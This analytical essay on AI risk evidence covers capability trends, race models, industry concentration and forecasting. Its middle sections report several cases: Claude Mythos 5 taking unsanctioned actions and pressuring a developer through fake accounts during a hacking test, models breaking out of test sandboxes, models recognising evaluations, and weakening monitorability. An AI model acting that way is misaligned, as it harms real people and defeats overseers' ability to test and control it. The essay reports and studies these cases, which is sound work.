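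These results make METR's doubling time of 3.6 months a better guide than seven months to the next year of progress on checkable software tasks. They provide weaker support for extrapolating two years ahead, because progress may have sped up as companies devoted a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep growing forever.

Epoch AI's hardware figures, by contrast, show slowing growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over much the same period, the growth of time horizons rose from about 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) to tenfold a year. Someone who followed only chip sales would have expected AI progress to slow.

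Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit the work better, and expects the pace to slow. This trend may bear more directly on accidents and misuse than model ability does, because capacity limits how many agents can work at once.

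### What has to happen between ability and harm

Participants in a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling described capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks. A chemical plant's stock of chlorine, for example, is a source of risk. The quantity of chlorine sets an upper limit on the damage, but the danger depends on the tanks, the staff and the distance to the nearest town.

Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm, gets access to a capable model, gets past its safeguards, and manages to do whatever the model cannot do for them. Loss of control requires that a model act against its developers' wishes and that the people and programs watching it fail to stop it. Growing capability can make some of these events more likely, but it may leave others unchanged or even make them rarer.

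Biology shows how much the remaining obstacles can matter. After AI had matched top virologists on written tests, Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial of whether it helps novices in the laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Among the 153 participants, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

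This trial is better evidence about the danger from novices than any written test, because it measures whether they can actually complete the tasks. It counts against the claim that a chatbot in 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. But its finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out an effect. If the trial had two equal groups, and 10% of the unaided novices completed the tasks, AI would have had to raise that share to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, which might still matter if many people tried.

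The trial also used models available in mid-2025, almost a year and a half ago, so it provides little evidence about models released in late 2026. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had about a twelfth of the time horizon of today's best public models. This does not mean that today's models are twelve times as helpful to novices, because time horizons on software tasks do not measure skill in teaching laboratory technique. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than another extrapolation. The new trial would also need to include people with some training, whom AI might help more than it helps beginners.

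### When a more capable model behaves better

Loss of control depends on how models behave as well as on what they can do. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

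Later models misbehaved much less than an earlier one in Anthropic's own tests, the opposite of what we would expect if misbehavior rose with capability. The tests place a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

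That is nearly a thirteenfold improvement within one family of models, while their skill at finding software flaws increased. It refutes the simple view that a more capable model must be a worse-behaved one. The total number of incidents could still rise, because it depends on how much work agents do:

incidents = number of tasks × share in which the agent misbehaves × share in which nobody stops it

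If incidents per task fell 13-fold but agents did 13 times as many tasks, and nothing else changed, there would be as many incidents as before. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.6-fold a year, capacity to run agents would grow that much in about 20 months. More skilled agents might also do more damage per incident. Even so, a developer that could repeat this reduction in incidents per task with each generation would probably keep ahead of the growth in use.

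The improvement is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's own tests, a pre-release version's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

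Anthropic and UK AISI ran different tests, but for a rough calculation, suppose that both figures applied to the same 1,000 scenarios. The model would have misbehaved in 31 of them and shown no suspicion of a test in 40. If all 31 cases of misbehavior were among those 40, the model would misbehave 78% of the time when it did not suspect a test, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5. If none were, it would misbehave only when it suspected a test. Its overall rate would be 3.1% in either case.

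The worst case is unlikely. A model can mention that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the hacking exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. This suggests that a test could exaggerate the danger from a model that is reckless only when it thinks no real people will be harmed.

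Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than the reason for the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

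Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Watching models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognize, would be the obvious way to find out, but this is getting harder. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let such monitors catch misbehavior and finds that many are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

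A fall from 39% to 3.1% is still more likely if training has improved than if it hasn't, so it should lower our estimate of the danger. But growing capability can weaken the evidence of safety even when the measured behavior improves, because good results are less informative when models are better at recognizing tests.

### Safe because it is not yet strong enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. In support, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The limitations it lists include the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale and that models recognize tests more often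 than the company believes.

METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

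The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their conclusion is an informed judgment, and it is more credible because it was partly unwelcome to Anthropic.

The reason METR gives for the low risk matters more than the rating. A zookeeper can let children stroke a lion cub because it is too small to hurt them. A year later, the zookeeper will need a fence or strong evidence that this lion is tame, even if it has never injured anyone. AI developers are in a similar position if their models are safe mainly because they are weak, since the developers are working to make them stronger.

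Does growth in capability then count as evidence of danger? It helps to split the risk in a given year into two parts:

risk this year = chance that a model could cause a catastrophe × chance that it would, if it could

To use made-up figures, a person who puts the first chance at 2% and the second at 5% estimates a yearly risk of 0.1%. If new models raise the first chance to 20%, her estimate rises tenfold to 1%, although she has learned nothing about whether AI would turn on people or whether safeguards would hold. Someone who puts the second chance at only 0.01% would also see a tenfold increase, but only to 0.002%.

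So growing capability is evidence that the danger will be greater in the near future than it is today, provided that the second probability does not fall as fast as the first rises. It is much weaker evidence about how large the danger will eventually be, at least for someone who, like Ben in the earlier example, expected the growth all along. Faster-than-expected growth does matter, mainly because it leaves less time to improve safeguards.

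Evidence about the second probability comes from sandbox tests, monitoring and studies of alignment, not from METR's graph. According to METR, that evidence was inadequate in the summer of 2026.

A developer that calls a model safe because it is too weak to do serious harm has to make that argument again for each more capable model, and at some point the argument fails. The developer then needs good evidence that its safeguards work or that the model can be trusted. If it has neither kind of evidence, the risk is unknown. That is worse than knowing the risk is low, but it does not prove that the risk is high.

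That point may be close for the dangers of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had far more access this time and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

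Outsiders cannot check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

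## What racing and consolidation among AI companies show

Anthropic redacted that evidence because of its competitors, so rivalry between AI companies has already kept some safety information from the public. But people who cite racing as a sign of danger fear that companies will skip precautions to stay ahead and cause a catastrophe, for example by losing control of an AI system. Consolidation would leave fewer companies to race, but some people fear it would give the remaining ones too much power over everyone else.

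### How a race could end in disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of the first fear. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
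- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The calculation is easiest when the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

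s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n) and the risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. The table shows the risk when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
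|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ (the importance of capability) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

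More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak or has a close rival has a reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates the case for making AI companies more open, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. The model is based on the assumptions that precautions slow a team down, that the first AI ends the race, and that teams cannot make binding agreements. The first assumption is doubtful for everyday products, since customers may refuse to buy an unreliable agent. The model is useful because it shows that teams can make a disaster likely even when all of them want to avoid one.

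*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

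This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of extinction while spending billions on AI. In this model, a firm whose warnings were sincere would behave the same way, so the spending doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere, though sceptics often treat it as such proof.

The model also complicates the case for treating growth in computing power as a sign of danger. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they can do more safety work, but above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous.

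### Playing the race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round.

Safe development moved a company forward one step and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 points instead of 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything:

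chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the others.

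The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

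The payoffs also made some unsafe play sensible. Against a rival who always chooses Safe in a nine-round game, the expected length, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the race and earns 110.4 points if there is no setback. Even in the 90% group, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99 points.

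Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. People might be more careful if they could harm others, or less careful if others would suffer most of the harm. The experiment is modest evidence that one competitor's recklessness makes others more reckless, but it gives little evidence of how much recklessness there will be.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

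Evidence from the companies is patchy. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. One person who tested the earlier GPT-4 had six months, and said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

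Testing time is an ambiguous measure because automated tests are faster, and a company that releases models often may be testing one very similar to its last. A more informative measure would be the number of serious problems that appeared after release and that a longer test would have caught.

Changes in the companies' commitments are better evidence that competition matters, because the companies mention it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any such decision. In effect, the policy allows the kind of copying that Fernández Domingos and Han observed.

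In February 2026, according to Time, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to restrict itself while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic promised instead to be more open about risks and to at least match its rivals' safety efforts.

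These changes are strong evidence that competition weakens promises, but weaker evidence that it makes models more dangerous. Anthropic's models escaped their test sandboxes much less often in November than an earlier model did, even though the pledge was no longer in force. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and neither company has yet published a case in which the old rule would have stopped a model that the new rule allowed.

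### Rivals discuss a speed limit

There is also evidence of restraint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Jakub Pachocki proposed in November that the whole industry accept limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea a week later. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

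Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word in a text (or, more precisely, the next piece of a word). A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures, which AI companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

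凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports two examples in which models' loss doesn't match their capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first, even though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

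Kaplan's objections are persuasive, and it is mildly encouraging that he made them, since a company that wanted only to look cooperative could have praised the proposal without mentioning its flaws. But neither company has accepted a limit. OpenAI does not say in its post where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. A company determined to race could publish the same post without giving anything up, so the post's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The September pause is better evidence because it involved a sacrifice, though it came after an escape, and the claim about the sacrifice is OpenAI's own.

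In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, one firm's promise to slow down makes its rivals slow down too, but only if they believe it. AI companies would probably need outside inspection to believe such a promise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing capability figures without any agreement could make the race worse by showing each company how close the others are.

### What 272 experts think of the race

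Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. These thresholds are far short of extinction. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 both if companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks and if they take practical, cost-effective ones.

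| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics, the study's term for racing, tied for the highest severity and had one of the largest reductions from precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall, but that cannot explain why the figure for racing fell by more than the figure for power centralization, which started higher. The experts seem to think that slowing a race is easier than breaking up concentrated power. They may be wrong, since they had to imagine the precautions for themselves.

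The percentages deserve less weight than the ranking. The experts were not proven forecasters, many had volunteered, and they rated only risks in their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most. The 95% interval for racing, 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects only the variation among these experts, not the chance that they share a bias.

Racing is also an odd item on a list of harms because it kills people only through something else, such as an unsafe model or a cyberattack, which have their own entries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) avoids this problem by calling race dynamics a "risk amplifier" that makes other risks more likely and more severe. Adding 16.6% for racing to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities probably counts some of the same catastrophes twice.

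### Can talk of a race start one?

People who want to keep building AI quickly often say that if they stop, someone worse will get there first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* questions this argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even if both would prefer a pause. Whether AI development fits this pattern depends on how dangerous the race is.

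Suppose that two countries each value winning at 10, a joint pause at 6, losing at 2, and a disaster at 0. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If one country races alone, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both race, it is 60%, and each is equally likely to win. The table shows what the first country can expect.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country pauses | 6 | 1 |
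| First country races | 5 | 2.4 |

The first country should now pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 58% likely to pause, and race otherwise. If speeches about a race lower its confidence that the rival will pause from 70% to 50%, it will start racing, although neither the technology nor the rival's plans have changed. If the chances of disaster were only 10% and 20%, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the countries would face a real prisoner's dilemma.

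Talk of an AI race could create one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could undermine cooperation on safety even if no race was under way.

The missile gap is a well-known precedent. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s.

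The precedent shows that a country can race against an opponent it has largely imagined, though not that talk alone caused the buildup, since the two countries had many other reasons to arm. AI companies have real rivals, and some Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. But close commercial competition doesn't show that a government is rushing towards superintelligence, and there is still no sign of the Chinese state merger that AI 2027 predicted. Anyone who justifies haste by pointing to a rival should have to produce evidence of what that rival is doing.

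### How concentrated is the industry?

Economists often measure consolidation with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest merge, the index rises to 40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American regulators call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, and presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800.

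The result for AI depends on which market one measures. In its 2025 report on generative AI in business, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a concentration index of 2,770, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures need outside confirmation, and shares can change quickly. By the same estimates, the market was highly concentrated, but the share of OpenAI, the leader in 2023, had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years.

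Chip supply is more concentrated. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's products provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. That share alone adds at least 3,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But Nvidia sells to many of the companies in the race, so its position is evidence that one supplier is powerful, but it doesn't show that few companies are racing.

User counts don't show companies' market shares. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a weekly figure of 1.2 billion users, while PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026) gives a monthly figure for Google. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in a monthly total but usually not in a weekly one, and many people use both products.

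Even perfectly accurate market shares would be a poor guide to racing. One company with 50% of a market and five with 10% each also score 3,000, the same as the four companies above. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be careful without risking its lead only if it knows it is far ahead, so the distance between competitors matters as well as their number.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*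 (October 2026). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a three-month lead has a time horizon about 1.8 times as long.

A company can therefore have a very large share of customers but only a small lead in capability. This counts against the fear that one company already has a monopoly on powerful AI. A small lead is less reassuring about misuse, because within a few months a model whose safeguards people can remove may be able to do whatever the best public model can do today. The gap is also larger than it looks, since the leading companies have stronger models they have not released, and running a downloaded model for millions of users still takes a lot of computing power.

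### Fewer racers, more power

In most versions of the race models, consolidation makes a catastrophe less likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can leave society better off. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford safety work. Consolidation could therefore reassure people who fear a race, even though it alarms those who fear concentrated power.

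OpenAI's leaders take the other side of this argument in *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that proposes limits, which credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Altman had worried in August that a few powerful companies would dominate AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. He has an interest in the question because he runs one of the companies most likely to dominate, but that doesn't make his worry wrong.

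Consolidation could reduce one of the two dangers while increasing the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies create a 1% yearly risk of losing control of AI and a 0.2% yearly risk that someone uses AI to seize lasting political power. If mergers leave two companies, the first risk might fall to 0.5% and the second might rise to 0.9%, increasing the total from 1.2% to 1.4%. But if the second risk rose only to 0.6%, the total would fall to 1.1%. The race models can't show whether the total would rise or fall because they contain no variable for political power.

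Some critics consider concentration harmful in itself. Saeri and colleagues describe an argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies and governments need their cooperation. Workers can strike, and customers can shop elsewhere. If AI could replace most workers and officials, whoever controlled it would have much less reason to listen to anyone else. This could happen even if nothing malfunctioned and no one released an unsafe product.

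On this view, a rising market share is a partial measurement of the harm itself, so asking for its likelihood ratio misses the point. This argument is serious, but it needs a better measure than market share. A company that sells 60% of chatbots has a profitable business, but its customers may still be able to leave within a day. It would be more worrying if hospitals, banks and ministries could no longer function without one company's models, or if the company could defy a court, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would not detect either of those.

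### Borrowed money

AI companies and their suppliers have also borrowed heavily, which creates a different kind of danger. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

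The Bank is concerned about a financial crisis, in which investors lose money, lenders cut back and people lose their jobs. That would be a serious harm, but the warning is not evidence that AI systems will escape control or help terrorists. A crash is most likely if AI disappoints investors, whereas a loss of control is most likely if AI becomes extremely capable.

Debt could still affect the race. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to grow quickly, so delaying a profitable model for another month of tests becomes more expensive.

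A crash would probably slow the growth of computing power, which would give safety researchers more time. But it might also bankrupt the weaker companies and let the strongest buy their chips and hire their staff cheaply, leaving the industry more concentrated.

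## Which future observations would change minds

A merger or a crash in AI shares could make one person more worried and another less, so people who already disagree may interpret each new trend in their own way for years. This is harder if they say in advance which events would change their estimates, and by how much. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to do this for human extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization. Events in 2026 make it possible to check some of the answers.

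### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much someone expects the answer to one question to change her forecast of something else. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%. She gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens she will raise her estimate to 18%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 8%. These figures are consistent, because her two possible future estimates average out to her present one:

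0.20 × 18% + 0.80 × 8% = 10%

If the average were 12%, she would already be expecting to become more worried, and should be more worried now.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure each change of mind by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a change from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, it is:

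D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This gives 0.0295 for the rise to 18% and 0.0024 for the fall to 8%. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.20 × 0.0295 + 0.80 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.0078

The result is also the improvement she expects in her logarithmic score on the extinction question. The most she could possibly learn is whether AI will in fact cause extinction. The value of that perfect answer is the entropy of her forecast, which measures her uncertainty:

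−0.10 × ln 0.10 − 0.90 × ln 0.90 ≈ 0.325

Learning about the event is worth about 2.4% of a perfect answer (0.0078 divided by 0.325). McCaslin and colleagues use this percentage as their main score.

A question about a shocking event can still score badly if the event seems unlikely. If the same forecaster would raise her estimate to 90% after some disaster, but gives the disaster only a 1-in-1,000 chance, the question scores about 0.5%.

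The score measures changes in belief, but those changes may not affect any decision. If the forecaster would support a precaution at any risk above 5%, she will support it whether the answer moves her estimate to 18% or 8%, so the answer has no practical value to her. If her threshold is 15%, the answer determines whether she supports the precaution.

### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

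McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

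Eight superforecasters judged all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. For a slower survey, the researchers selected 13 of the questions, mostly ones that had scored well, and added ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also answered a few questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

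The table gives scores for some of the questions, as percentages of the value of a perfect answer.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
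| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will be fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| No AI system is both broadly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
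| AI reaches "human-machine intelligence parity" | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

None of the ten popular questions scored above 0.28% with the superforecasters. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). However, the researchers chose most of their own questions for high scores and chose the popular ones only for popularity. They also included two random questions from the bottom half of their list, which scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular ones. Much of the advantage may therefore come from discarding weak questions, which forecasting sites could also do.

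The order of the top questions is not reliable either. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25%. Without that forecaster, the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. None of the differences between questions' average scores were statistically significant.

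Another drawback of the question about mass deaths is that a million people would have to die before anyone learned the answer, and the score doesn't account for this. A less informative sign that appears before the harm would be more useful to a government.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four signs: mass deaths, people shut out of services, a shutdown of a power-seeking system, and cheap pathogens. By then, their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. If all four signs appeared, it would rise to about 10%, which is still lower than the experts' initial estimate. If none appeared, it would fall to about 0.3%.

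### What the revenue question asked

The third-highest score went to a question about an industry trend, namely whether revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would at least double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. At least one of four named market research firms had to report that it had.

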